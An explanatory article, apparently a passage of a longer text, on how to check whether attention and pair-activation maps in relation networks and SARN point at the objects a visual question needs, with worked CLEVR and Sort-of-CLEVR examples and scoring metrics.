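# Using attention maps and relational activations to check which object pairs a visual reasoning network uses

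## How a relation network answers a question about objects

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about an image. Some questions concern a single object ("what shape is the red object?"). Others are relational, meaning that the answer depends on how two or more objects relate to each other, as in "what shape is the object furthest from the red one?" In the late 2010s, researchers built neural networks that answer relational questions by comparing parts of an image two at a time. After such a network answers, a researcher can check whether the pairs that produced large outputs are the ones needed to answer the question. This check uses attention maps, which show how much weight the network gave each position in the image, and activation maps, which show how large an output each pair produced.

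The relation network (2017) and its attention-based successor SARN (2018) are the simplest networks for learning the check because they are small enough that one can list every object pair. Vision-language models have since replaced them. These are language models that take in an image as a sequence of tokens, each representing a patch. People also read their attention maps as a record of which parts of the image the model used, but Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* that the maps often mislead.

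Researchers designed networks specifically for relational questions because ordinary networks did badly on them. In a 2020 review, *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, Stabinger, Peer and colleagues explain that a perceptual concept such as "cup" can apply to one thing, while a relational concept such as "same" or "stronger than" needs at least two. Image classifiers had by then passed human accuracy on many perceptual tasks, but Stabinger and colleagues found that relational tasks were still hard for the architectures of the day. They expected attention to be part of any efficient solution.

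### CLEVR and Sort-of-CLEVR

Two synthetic datasets supply most of the questions. For *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) generated 100,000 rendered images and about a million questions. Each image contains three to ten objects, each a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. Johnson and colleagues worried that question-answering systems were doing something similar. If most questions about what covers the ground come with pictures of snow, a system can learn to answer "snow" without using the picture.

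As precautions, they sampled questions so that the possible answers come up about equally often within each question family, and they attached to every question a program of elementary steps that gives the answer when run on the true list of objects. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers test such models, gives a short example: keep the red things, find what is to the left, count.

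Sort-of-CLEVR is a much simpler dataset related to CLEVR. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it alongside the relation network in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (2017), because CLEVR does not sort its questions by how relational they are. It has 10,000 images of 75 by 75 pixels, each containing six flat shapes. Each shape is randomly a square or a circle, and no two shapes in an image share a colour, so a colour always identifies exactly one shape.

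Each image has ten non-relational and ten relational questions, and each question is about one object, called its reference object. The non-relational questions ask for the reference object's shape, whether it is on the left or right, or whether it is at the top or bottom. The relational questions ask for the shape of the object closest to it, the shape of the object furthest from it, or how many objects share its shape. Each question is given to the network as a string of 11 bits rather than in English, with six bits for the colour of the reference object and five for the type of question.

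### The relation network, step by step

The image first passes through a convolutional network, a stack of layers that slide small filters over the previous layer's output. The result is a square grid of positions, each holding a list of numbers, one per filter in the last layer. Santoro and colleagues call each position an "object", but that word is misleading for geometric reasons, and "cell" is safer.

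Next, the network attaches to each cell its coordinates in the grid. Without them, a cell would contain little information about its position, and questions about distance would be nearly impossible to answer. The network receives the question as a vector *q*. For Sort-of-CLEVR, *q* is the bit string itself, and for CLEVR it is the final state of a small recurrent network that has processed the words one by one.

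Then comes the part that gives the network its name. A small network *g* takes two cells and the question, and outputs a list of numbers. The same *g*, with the same weights, runs on every pair of cells. The relation network adds up all the outputs, and a second small network *f* turns the sum into a score for each possible answer:

$$\text{answer scores} = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

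Here $o_i$ and $o_j$ are the lists of numbers for cells *i* and *j*, including their coordinates. The numbering of the cells doesn't affect the result, because a sum is the same in any order. Sharing one *g* also lets the network learn a comparison once and apply it to every pair. Santoro and colleagues point out that an ordinary network that received all the objects at once would have to learn the same comparison separately for every possible pairing.

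*g* takes one pair of cells as input. It can compute how far apart they are, but it generally can't determine whether a third cell is nearer. Finding the nearest object requires comparing pairs, and only *f* receives information from all of them. For example, *g* could produce large outputs for close pairs and tiny ones for distant pairs, so that the nearest object dominates the sum and *f* can determine its shape. In a network that had learned this, large outputs would mark the pairs that matter. But the equation doesn't require this. *g* could just as well give the important pair a small but distinctive output, which *f* could learn to detect.

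The relation network answered 95.5% of CLEVR test questions correctly. People scored 92.6%, and the best earlier model trained only on images and questions scored 68.5%, or 76.6% after Santoro and colleagues retuned it. On Sort-of-CLEVR, the relation network scored above 94% on both relational and non-relational questions. When Santoro and colleagues replaced its pairwise module with an ordinary multi-layer network, accuracy on the relational questions did not rise above 63%. On "closest" and "furthest" questions alone, it was 52.3%, roughly what guessing between square and circle would give.

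### SARN: find the reference object first

In *SARN*, An, Lyu and Cho (2018) of Seoul National University observed that relation networks do unnecessary work. Finding the object closest to A only requires locating A and comparing it with every other object, but a relation network also computes how B relates to C. Their sequential attention relational network (SARN) splits the work into two stages.

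In the first stage, a small attention network *a* takes each cell together with the question and gives the cell a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights $a_i$ that are positive and add up to one. SARN then uses the weights to blend all the cells into a single reference vector:

$$a_i = a(o_i, q), \qquad ro = \sum_i a_i\, o_i$$

In the second stage it pairs this reference vector with every cell, adds up the results as before, and passes the sum to *f*:

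$$\text{answer scores} = f\Big(\sum_i g(o_i, ro, q)\Big)$$

Each cell includes its coordinates, so the blend averages those too. If the weight is split evenly between two neighbouring cells, the reference vector's coordinates lie halfway between them, which is sensible for an object that straddles both. But if the two cells are at opposite ends of the image, the coordinates fall in the middle, where there may be no object. A badly placed attention map should therefore make answers to questions about distance much less accurate, unless the network encodes position in some other way.

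For a grid of *n* cells, the relation network runs *g* on *n*² pairs, while SARN runs it on *n*. That is 625 pairs against 25 on a 5×5 grid, and 4,096 against 64 on an 8×8 grid. The 625 pairs include each pair in both orders and each cell paired with itself; without the reversed pairs and self-pairs, there are 300. SARN also runs its attention network once per cell, so a fairer comparison for the 5×5 grid is 50 runs of a small network against 625.

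An and colleagues tested both networks on a modified Sort-of-CLEVR. They added questions about the colour of the closest and furthest objects, and asked all eight question types about each of the six objects, for a total of 48 questions per image. They trained on 9,800 images and tested on 200. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Question | SARN | Relation network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the closest object | 90.75 | 86.33 |
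| Shape of the closest object | 93.92 | 88.42 |
| Colour of the furthest object | 93.75 | 84.17 |
| Shape of the furthest object | 96.33 | 90.25 |
| Number of objects of the same shape | 99.67 | 100 |
| All relational questions | 94.88 | 89.83 |
| All non-relational questions | 99.84 | 99.81 |

SARN outperforms the relation network only on questions about distance. The relation network made no mistakes on counting. Colour questions are a stricter test than shape questions, because a network that picks the wrong neighbour will still get its shape right about half the time.

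The five-point gap on relational questions needs careful interpretation because An and colleagues gave every model the same modest size, with three layers of 128 units in *g*. The relation network that Santoro and colleagues ran on the original Sort-of-CLEVR had four layers of 2,000 units and more filters in its convolutional layers, and it scored above 94%. The questions also differ, so the two results are not exactly comparable. Still, 89.83% is best read as the accuracy of a small relation network, and the comparison as evidence that SARN performs better when both networks are small. An and colleagues also report only one figure per model, with no spread over repeated training runs. Their second reason for preferring SARN was that its internal maps looked sensible to them and the relation network's did not.

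### Why a cell is not an object

A researcher can use a map over cells to learn about objects only if the cells match the objects, and they match poorly. Santoro and colleagues say that one of their "objects" might cover background, a physical object, a texture, or several physical objects.

The severity of this problem depends on the convolutional layers, which the papers don't all describe fully. For CLEVR, Santoro and colleagues report using four layers of 3×3 filters with a stride of 2, so the filter moves two positions at a time and each layer roughly halves the width of the grid. For Sort-of-CLEVR, they give the number of filters but not their size or stride. The SARN paper also gives only the number of layers and filters, four layers of 32 filters.

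Judging by public code, the grid in the SARN paper is probably 5×5. A relation network for Sort-of-CLEVR on GitHub uses four 3×3 convolutional layers with stride 2 and one pixel of padding, which shrink a 75-pixel-wide image to 38, 19, 10 and finally 5 positions across. MI-Prometheus' *Source code for miprometheus.models.relational_net.conv_input_model* has the same four layers and turns a 128-pixel-wide image into an 8×8 grid. Neither is SARN's own code, but An and colleagues refer to cells 0 and 23 in a relation network example, which fits a 5×5 grid with cells numbered from 0 to 24.

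Given those layers, the region of the image that can affect one cell, its receptive field, follows from a formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it, and one more pixel completes the total:

$$2\,(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) + 1 = 31$$

So a cell draws on a window up to 31 pixels wide in an image 75 pixels wide, or up to about a sixth of the image's area. Neighbouring windows are centred 16 pixels apart, so they overlap by 15 pixels. Windows at the border extend past the edge of the image and cover less of it. The first window in each row covers only 16 pixels of the image's width.

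Take a shape ten pixels wide that spans pixels 20 to 29 both across and down. It lies entirely inside the windows of four cells. Any of the four could carry the information that the shape is there, or all of them could carry some. And a window of 31 pixels has room for several such shapes, so one cell may well mix two objects. A pair of cells can therefore stand for two objects, for one object paired with itself, or for two patches of empty background. (SARN may blur things further. It uses layer normalization, which rescales features by their average and spread, and if it takes these over the whole grid then a trace of the entire image reaches every cell.)

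An and colleagues chose soft attention, which takes a weighted sum over cells, because a single cell might hold only part of the reference object and the sum can combine the parts. They tested this idea by enlarging images and objects together, from 64 pixels to 128, so that each object covers more cells. SARN's accuracy on relational questions rose from 89.5% to 94.4%, while the relation network's fell from 84.2% to 82.1%.

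Their explanation is that each of the relation network's cells now holds a smaller fragment of an object. This can't be the whole explanation, because their baseline without pairs, which also works on single cells, improved from 81.2% to 86.3%. The number of pairs may matter more. If the layers have stride 2, the larger images increase the relation network's pairs from 256 to 4,096. Nearly all of these pairs are irrelevant to any one question, but the network includes them all in its sum.

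### Attention, activation and contribution

Three quantities are easy to confuse when reading maps of these networks.

In SARN, the attention weight $a_i$ multiplies $o_i$, the vector for cell *i*, and the reference vector is the sum of these products. A cell with a large weight therefore adds little if the numbers in its vector are small. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about transformers, the networks behind today's language models. In the language model BERT, the marker that separates passages of text draws very large attention weights, and earlier work had taken such weights as a measure of importance. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the vectors that the weights multiply. They found that for this marker, larger weights tend to go with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two tend to cancel.

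Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the account. Write $v_i$ for the vector at position *i* and *y* for the weighted sum. The share of *y* that comes from position *i* is then

$$c_i = a_i \times \frac{\lVert v_i \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} \times \cos(v_i, y)$$

These shares add up to one, and a share is negative when its vector points against the total. The shares can differ greatly from the attention weights. For example, if two cells have weights 0.8 and 0.2 and vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 2), the weighted sum is (0.08, 0.4). The first cell has 80% of the attention but supplies about 4% of the result.

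Cunningham and Muça Cirone checked their measure on four language models by blanking out the tokens it ranked highest and recording how much worse the model's predictions became. At every removal rate, the predictions worsened more than when they chose tokens by attention weight. They never removed the tokens that receive high attention whatever the text is about, since deleting those disrupts a model for other reasons.

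An activation is the size of a network component's output. An and colleagues add up the numbers that *g* outputs for a pair across all its channels and plot the total, which is the pair activation. This total counts every channel equally, but *f* applies learned weights, which may give some channels no effect or make them count against an answer. Suppose *g* has two channels and outputs (9, 0) for one pair and (0, 2) for another, and *f* doesn't use the first channel. The first pair's activation is 9 and the second's is 2, but only the second pair affects the answer.

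Other networks show the same gap between how active a part is and how much it affects the output. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) found that the images that most strongly activate a part of an image classifier are not always those for which that part is useful to the prediction. In language models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes internal features whose activity matches a concept in the input from features that push the output towards that concept. The first kind were relatively ineffective for steering the model's output, even when they looked relevant.

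Finally, contribution is how much the answer score depends on a given cell, object or pair. Researchers want to know this, but neither map measures it directly. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's shares come closer than raw attention, but they only go as far as the output of an attention layer. In SARN, the reference vector must still pass through *g*, the sum and *f* to produce an answer. A map is faithful if it reflects what the answer depends on, whether or not it looks sensible to a person.

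Reading such maps is a form of post-hoc inspection, which computes an explanation from a trained network without changing it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, count attention maps among the post-hoc methods, along with heat maps that trace a prediction back to the input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) contrasts post-hoc explanation with transparency, which means understanding the mechanism itself, but says the distinction isn't absolute.

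SARN is a borderline case. Its two stages are there by design, and every answer passes through the attention weights and the pair outputs. But An and colleagues describe no training signal that specifies where the attention network should find the reference object or which pairs should produce large outputs from *g*. Any pattern in the maps is therefore a by-product of training the network to answer correctly.

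## Writing down which objects and pairs a question needs

Training provides no standard for judging the maps, so a researcher who wants to check one has to write down which objects and pairs someone would need to consult to answer each question. The researcher should do this before looking at any map, because it is easy to come up with an explanation afterwards that makes a map look sensible.

Take the question "what colour is the object furthest from the blue one?" If the map is bright at the furthest object, the network seems to have found the answer. If it is bright at the second furthest, the network seems to have been comparing candidates. If it is bright at every object, the network seems to have compared them all. Each reading is reasonable, but if a researcher would accept any of them after seeing the map, hardly any map could be evidence against the network.

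Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, compare this kind of visual inspection to a Rorschach test and warn that it invites cherry-picking. They want researchers to state beforehand which outcomes would support or refute a hypothesis.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers test their interpretations of such maps. In 11 papers on agents that learn to play video games, they found 46 claims that relied on heat maps of the screen. For 40 of these claims, the researchers reasoned back from the map and the agent's behaviour to what the agent had learned, with some forming their explanation before they saw the map and others afterwards. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

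Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim about a heat map in a fixed form: which things are bright, what the agent has therefore learned, and what it does as a result. They tested a popular explanation of heat maps from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. A bright area over a gap in the bricks is taken to suggest that the agent aims for gaps. When they mirrored the bricks, the bright pattern did not move with the gap, which counted against the explanation. For the question about blue, the claim might be that the pair containing the blue object and the object furthest from it has the highest value, because the network has learned to rank objects by their distance from blue, and so it answers with the furthest object's colour. A researcher can test this by moving the objects.

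### A worked scene

Suppose the six shapes in a Sort-of-CLEVR image each fill exactly one cell of a 5×5 grid, with the cells numbered row by row:

| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 blue | 7 | 8 green | 9 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 grey | 13 | 14 |
| 15 yellow | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 red | 24 |

Blue, green and orange are circles, and grey, yellow and red are squares. Red is three rows below blue and two columns across, so it is √(9 + 4) = 3.61 cells away. The other distances from blue are 1.41 to grey, 2 to green, 2.24 to yellow and 3.16 to orange. The scene is simpler than a real image, where several cells can carry information about one shape and the researcher would have to list them all.

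The required objects and pairs are those that a stated procedure for answering the question must use. For "furthest from blue" there are two defensible lists. The short list contains only blue–red, the pair that gives the answer. The long list contains all five pairs that include blue, because identifying 3.61 as the largest distance requires knowing the other four. The procedure that An and colleagues describe fits the long list, since it finds the reference object, measures its distance to every other object, and sorts the distances. When they judge maps, though, they look for high values at the answer object.

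| Question | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object furthest from blue | blue–red | all five pairs with blue |
| Colour of the object nearest to blue | blue–grey | all five pairs with blue |
| How many other objects share blue's shape | blue–green, blue–orange | all five pairs with blue |
| Shape of the blue object | no pairs | no pairs |

The long list is the same for the nearest and the furthest object, so a score based on it doesn't show which one a network was looking for. The short list differs between the two, but a network that compares all five pairs, and therefore has high values for all of them, scores lower against it.

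For a counting question, the short list has only the matching pairs, although someone answering it would also have to check the pairs that don't match. A network might not need pairs, because it could count the circles and the squares, identify the blue object's shape, and report the total for that shape. An and colleagues trained a baseline without pairs, and it got 99.33% of the counting questions right.

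The question about blue's own shape requires only the blue object, but a relation network still has to answer it from pairs. Cell 6 appears in 49 of the 625 pairs, and any of them could provide blue's shape. In SARN, all 25 pairs include the reference vector. So for this question a researcher can predict that SARN's attention map will be bright at cell 6, but not which pair will have a high activation.

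Six objects form 15 pairs, and ten of these, such as grey–orange, don't include blue. Neither list contains any of these ten pairs, so high values on them count against a map whichever list the researcher uses.

### Masks from CLEVR's programs

With CLEVR's programs, researchers don't have to write these lists by hand. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the program starts with `scene`, which returns every object. Then `filter_shape` keeps the cylinders, `unique` checks that there is exactly one, and `relate` returns everything behind it. A second `filter_shape` keeps the cubes, a second `unique` checks that there is only one, and `query_color` returns its colour. The objects that these steps return form a list of required objects, and a mask marks the pixels they cover.

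Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, generated masks this way for about 140,000 new questions on 10,000 images. They used the masks to evaluate attribution methods, which divide an answer score among parts of the input. About 40,000 of the questions concern a single object, so the mask is that object. For the 100,000 complex questions, they say there is no unique way to define the relevant objects, so they made several masks for each.

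One of their example questions depends on which objects are the same size as a shiny sphere. The program keeps the shiny objects, keeps the spheres among them, checks that only one is left (a small brown sphere), and finds the other objects of that size. The table below lists the four masks, and its last column gives the average share of the image each mask covers across all the complex questions.

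| Mask | Objects included | In the example | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Those returned by a `unique` step | The small brown sphere | 5.1% |
| Unique First-non-empty | The Unique objects, plus the last set in the program that isn't empty | Also the other small objects: a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube | 6.4% |
| Union | Those returned by any step after `scene` | Also the remaining shiny object, a large purple cylinder | 12.0% |
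| All Objects | Every object in the image | Everything | 16.2% |

(If a program has two branches, the First-non-empty mask takes a set from each.)

About a tenth of the complex questions have no Unique mask, because their programs never single out one object. Arras and colleagues also excluded from the scoring questions that involve counting, on which their relation network was less accurate, and "is there a…?" questions whose true answer is no, since the image contains no matching object.

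These masks list objects rather than pairs, and they omit some of the comparisons on a long list. If the example image also contained a large matte cube, someone answering the question would have to compare its size with the sphere's to rule it out. But no step after `scene` returns the cube, so even the Union mask leaves it out.

A program can also include objects that the answer doesn't depend on. Johnson and colleagues give the example of asking what color the cube behind the cylinder is, in an image with a cylinder and two cubes. Both cubes are brown, so a network can answer correctly without finding the cylinder. They cut each program down as far as they could without changing its answer and called the result the effective question, which in this case is "What color is the cube?" In the systems they tested, accuracy on questions about an object's attributes seemed unrelated to the length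 of the full program but fell as the effective question got longer, as one would expect if the systems often answered without the unnecessary steps.

A network can also use position as a shortcut. A question about the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere is easy to answer without the sphere if only one purple cube lies in the front half of the image. Similarly, on the 5×5 grid, an object in cell 24 would be the furthest from blue wherever the other objects were. A map that misses a required object is therefore evidence that the network didn't follow the stated procedure, but the network may still have had a good basis for its answer.

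### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

Once the list is fixed, Arras and colleagues score a map against it in two ways. Write $R_k$ for the map's value at position *k*, and *M* for the set of required positions. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that falls on the required positions:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} R_k}{\sum_{k} R_k}$$

For rank accuracy, take as many of the highest-valued positions as there are required positions, and call this set *T*. The score is the share of required positions that are in *T*:

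$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T \cap M|}{|M|}$$

Both formulas work for pixels, cells or pairs. Suppose SARN answers a "furthest from blue" question, and its pair activations are 10 for red's cell, 6 for orange's, 4 for yellow's, 3 for the empty cell 24, 2 for green's, and 0 everywhere else, including grey's cell. The total is 25. Each value is for the pair of that cell and the reference vector, so the short list contains only cell 23. The long list contains the cells of the five objects other than blue.

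On the short list, mass accuracy is 10/25, or 40%, and rank accuracy is 100%, because the highest value is at red. On the long list, mass accuracy is 22/25, or 88%. The five highest values include the empty cell but not grey, so rank accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. A paper could report the same map as 40% or 88% accurate, which is another reason to choose the list first.

Mass accuracy only makes sense if no value is negative. If the values on the list add up to 5 and the rest add up to −4, the score is 500%. Arras and colleagues therefore convert their maps to non-negative values, for example by squaring them. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, object that this can count evidence against an answer as evidence for it. They instead average the share of positive value inside the mask and the share of negative value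 outside it. Anyone scoring pair activations faces the same choice if *g* can output negative numbers.

### What a score has to beat

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative map would get. The simplest such map is uniform, with the same value everywhere. Its mass accuracy equals the share of positions that are on the list, and a random ranking gets the same rank accuracy on average. In the SARN example, this share is 4% for the short list and 20% for the long list, so the 40% score is ten times the uniform level and the 88% score is only 4.4 times. For a relation network's 625 pairs, the share is much lower, at 0.3% for blue–red and 1.6% for all five pairs with blue, counting both orders of each pair.

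For CLEVR-XAI, the average uniform levels are the image shares listed in the table of masks. The average for single-object questions is 2.6%, but individual masks cover from 0.2% to 12.5% of the image, so it is best to compare each score with the uniform level for its own question.

Results from Cedro and Chlebus show how much comparing scores with the random level can change their interpretation. They computed rank accuracy for 11 image classifiers and five attribution methods on three datasets. Scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on X-rays of COVID infections, 0.29 to 0.46 on photographs of pets, and 0.01 to 0.03 on X-rays of collapsed lungs. The masks cover 18.1%, 29.7% and 1.4% of the image respectively, so the best score on collapsed lungs, though only 0.03, is a little over twice the random level, as is the best score on COVID infections. The best score on pets is about one and a half times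 the random level. The worst scores are close to random or below it on all three datasets.

A map can beat a uniform map just by highlighting objects, which stand out from a plain background whatever the question is. In the worked scene, a map with equal values at all six objects and nothing elsewhere has a mass accuracy of 5/6, or 83%, on the long list, only slightly below the example map's 88%. On the short list, the same equal-valued map scores 17%, well below the example map's 40%. Masks that cover many objects generally have this problem. On CLEVR-XAI, the best attribution methods put over 90% of their total value on the All Objects mask, which doesn't depend on the question. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods and used pixel-level masks to show that apparent gains came largely from a saturated metric rather than accurate localisation.

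A researcher can check for this by scoring the network's map for another question about the same image against the original list. If that map scores as well as the original question's map, the score reflects the image and not the question. This test only works if the two questions have different lists. "Furthest from yellow" is a good choice with the short list, since its answer is orange rather than red, but a poor one with the long list, because four of its five cells are also on blue's list.

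The last comparison is with an untrained network of the same design. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave image classifiers random weights and found that some attribution methods produced almost the same maps as they had with trained weights. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It recommends testing findings against randomised networks, because some effects are large compared with chance but not compared with those in a randomised network.

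An untrained SARN used as a reference may well produce a pair map that picks out objects, because convolutional layers with random weights still respond differently to a coloured shape and to plain background. The outcome of the comparison can also depend on the task. Adebayo and colleagues found that one attribution method, guided backpropagation, failed their test while plain gradients passed, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructed tasks on which the two did equally well in a modified version of the test.

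*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only part of the network, which gives a more specific comparison. In SARN, a researcher could reset the weights of *g* and keep the trained convolutional and attention layers. If the pair map scored just as well afterwards, the score would not be evidence that *g* had learned to compare distances.

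## Reading the attention map over the reference object

SARN's attention stage only has to find the reference object. For any question about the blue object, the stage's list contains only that object, whether the question asks for its shape or its furthest neighbour.

To get the map, a researcher runs the trained network on an image and a question and saves the weights that the softmax outputs. A 5×5 grid has 25 weights, $a_0$ to $a_{24}$. The researcher should score these 25 numbers as they are, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image only to display it. Enlarging usually fills in values between the cells, which produces a smooth bright patch that looks more precise than 25 numbers can be. It also hides how much of the image each cell draws on. In a 75-pixel image, each cell of the enlarged map is 15 pixels wide but may draw on a window 31 pixels wide.

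Measuring how often the attention stage succeeds takes many maps, and the SARN test set gives 9,600, one for every question about every image. For each map, the researcher can compute mass accuracy and check whether the highest weight falls on the reference object, then average both results for each type of question. Comparing a map with one for another question about the same image also works well, because changing the colour in the question changes the whole list.

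Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, computed an average of this kind for a network that writes captions for photographs. Whenever the network produced a word for an object, such as "dog", they enlarged its 14×14 attention map and measured how well it matched the object's bounding box, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.54, against 0.24 for maps with 20 of the 196 positions switched on at random. It is fairer to compare the random maps with maps of the 20 positions where the network's attention was highest, all set to the same value, which scored 0.43.

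There is no such average for SARN. An and colleagues show sample maps in which the weights pick out the correct object, including one for a question about the object nearest to the blue one and one for a question about the object furthest from it. Readers can't tell from selected examples how many of the 9,600 maps also pick out the correct object. *Visual Question Reasoning on General Dependency Tree* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that attends to the image once for each important word in the question. The network correctly answered 96.2% of the relational questions in the same dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, but the paper also gives only a few examples as evidence that it attends to the right objects.

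The SARN samples show that the attention network learned to use the part of the question vector that encodes the colour. An and colleagues didn't build this in, since they gave the network the whole vector, including the question type. The maps for all eight questions about blue should be nearly identical, so a researcher can compare them to check how well the network learned this. The network scores each cell from that cell and the question alone, so it generally can't identify the object furthest from the blue one. But it could learn to give higher scores to cells near the corners when the question type is "furthest", because distant objects are often there. If the maps shift towards the corners for these questions, the first stage is doing more than finding the reference object.

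### A worked map

Suppose the question is about the object furthest from blue in the scene from the previous section. SARN puts a weight of 0.70 on cell 6 (blue), 0.15 on cell 7 (empty) and 0.10 on cell 12 (grey), and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over the other 22 cells. The weight on blue is 17.5 times the 0.04 that a uniform map would give it.

In a real image, cell 7 might hold the edge of the blue shape. If the researcher had listed it for that reason, the score would be 0.85, which is 10.6 times the uniform level of 0.08.

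The reference vector is the blend

$$ro = 0.70\,o_6 + 0.15\,o_7 + 0.10\,o_{12} + \frac{0.05}{22}\sum_{\text{other } i} o_i$$

so some of grey ends up in it. Suppose each colour has its own channel, with a value of 1 in a cell that holds a shape of that colour and 0 elsewhere. The reference vector then has 0.70 in the blue channel, 0.10 in the grey channel and about 0.002 in each of the other four. *g* receives a description of an object that is mostly blue and slightly grey.

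The position shifts as well. Counting rows and columns from 0, blue is at row 1, column 1, but the blended coordinates are row 1.15, column 1.30, about a third of a cell away. Measured from the blended position, red is still the furthest object, at 3.31 cells against 2.93 for orange, and grey is still the nearest. The leak would change neither answer in this scene, but it could change the answer in one where two objects are almost equally far from blue.

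The blend depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT the lengths typically range from 0.78 to 1.22 times their average. In a network that translates German into English, multiplying the weights by the lengths identified corresponding words more accurately than using the weights alone.

The lengths may matter more in SARN, because cells that contain objects can have longer vectors than background cells. *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention* (Malinowski, Doersch and colleagues, 2018) found that the length of a cell's vector indicated its relevance well enough to be used for selecting cells. In the worked map, grey's weight of 0.10 could therefore add more to the reference vector than the empty cell's 0.15. A researcher can check this by drawing a second map of each cell's weight multiplied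 by the length of its vector.

### Soft and hard attention

Malinowski and colleagues object to soft attention, which SARN uses, because its weights are never exactly zero in practice, so irrelevant background can affect the output. Hard attention avoids this by passing on only the selected cells.

*Relationships from Entity Stream* (Andrews and Witteveen, 2019) compared soft and hard attention on Sort-of-CLEVR. Its network also divides the image into a 5×5 grid, but attends to the grid several times. At each step, a recurrent network produces a query, which is used to retrieve a vector from the grid. A second recurrent network processes the sequence of retrieved vectors, called the "entity stream", and produces the answer. In the soft version, each retrieved vector is a blend of the grid cells, as in SARN. In the hard version, the network adds random noise to the attention scores and retrieves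 a single cell. The soft version answered 95% of relational questions correctly, while the hard version and a relation network each answered 93%.

Andrews and Witteveen introduced the hard version because soft attention lets the network "cheat" on counting questions. It can attend to every square at once and estimate their number from the blended result, without retrieving them one by one. SARN could learn a similar shortcut, since its attention network also receives the question type. Its map for "how many objects share blue's shape?" might then be bright at several circles, and the reference vector would no longer describe the blue object. This is another reason to score each type of question separately.

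Their sample maps also show a problem with scoring attention over several steps. In the first step, the hard version seems to choose a cell "carelessly", which they attribute to the lack of any benefit from finding the right object early. Averaging the score over all steps would count that choice as an error even if the network went on to retrieve every required object. It makes more sense to check whether each required object appears anywhere in the stream.

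Hard attention doesn't guarantee an informative map either. Malinowski and colleagues combined it with a relation network on CLEVR, keeping the 16 of 64 cells with the longest vectors. This cut the number of pairs from 4,096 to 256, and accuracy was 93.9%, against 95.5% for the original relation network. They found that the selected cells covered all the important objects in the image, so the map shows which cells the network could use, but not which object the question is about.

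### Correct answers from misplaced attention

SARN's accuracy does not guarantee that it attends to the right object. Pandey and colleagues tested whether an accurate network does so, using one that blends its inputs in the same way as SARN. Each of their images was a mosaic of nine small photographs. One showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the other eight came from seven other categories. The network had to name the car, plane or bird, and nothing in its training indicated which photograph that was.

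With an ordinary softmax, the network gave the right answer 95.0% of the time, averaged over three training runs, but its highest attention weight was on the right photograph only 79.8% of the time. Pandey and colleagues also tried alternatives to softmax designed to concentrate the weights on fewer photographs.

| How the network turns scores into weights | Correct answers | Highest weight on the right photograph |
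|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 |
| Softmax, with a training penalty for spread-out weights | 94.8 | 80.0 |
| Sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero | 95.8 | 91.4 |
| Spherical softmax, which uses squared scores | 95.2 | 91.1 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 |

These networks blended the raw photographs, whereas SARN blends the output of convolutional layers. When Pandey and colleagues did something similar to SARN, the softmax network attended to the right photograph 86.2% of the time and the sparsemax network 85.5%, so sparsemax had no advantage. The hard attention network answered only 74.5% of questions correctly.

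With small artificial examples, they identified three ways in which a network can be accurate while attending to the wrong place:

- The attention part mistakes one category for background, and the classifier learns to recognise the odd blends that result.
- Neither part is capable of doing its own job correctly, but their errors cancel out.
- The classifier is powerful enough to read the answer from an almost even blend, so the attention part never has to learn where to look.

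In all three cases, the network reached 100% accuracy even though its attention was in the right place only about 70% of the time. Like these networks, SARN learns only from whether its answers are correct, so any of the three cases could also occur in SARN.

### Does a high weight mean the network used the cell?

Even if the attention weights fall on the right object, the network's answer may not depend on them. Researchers debated this in 2019, mostly over networks that classify text.

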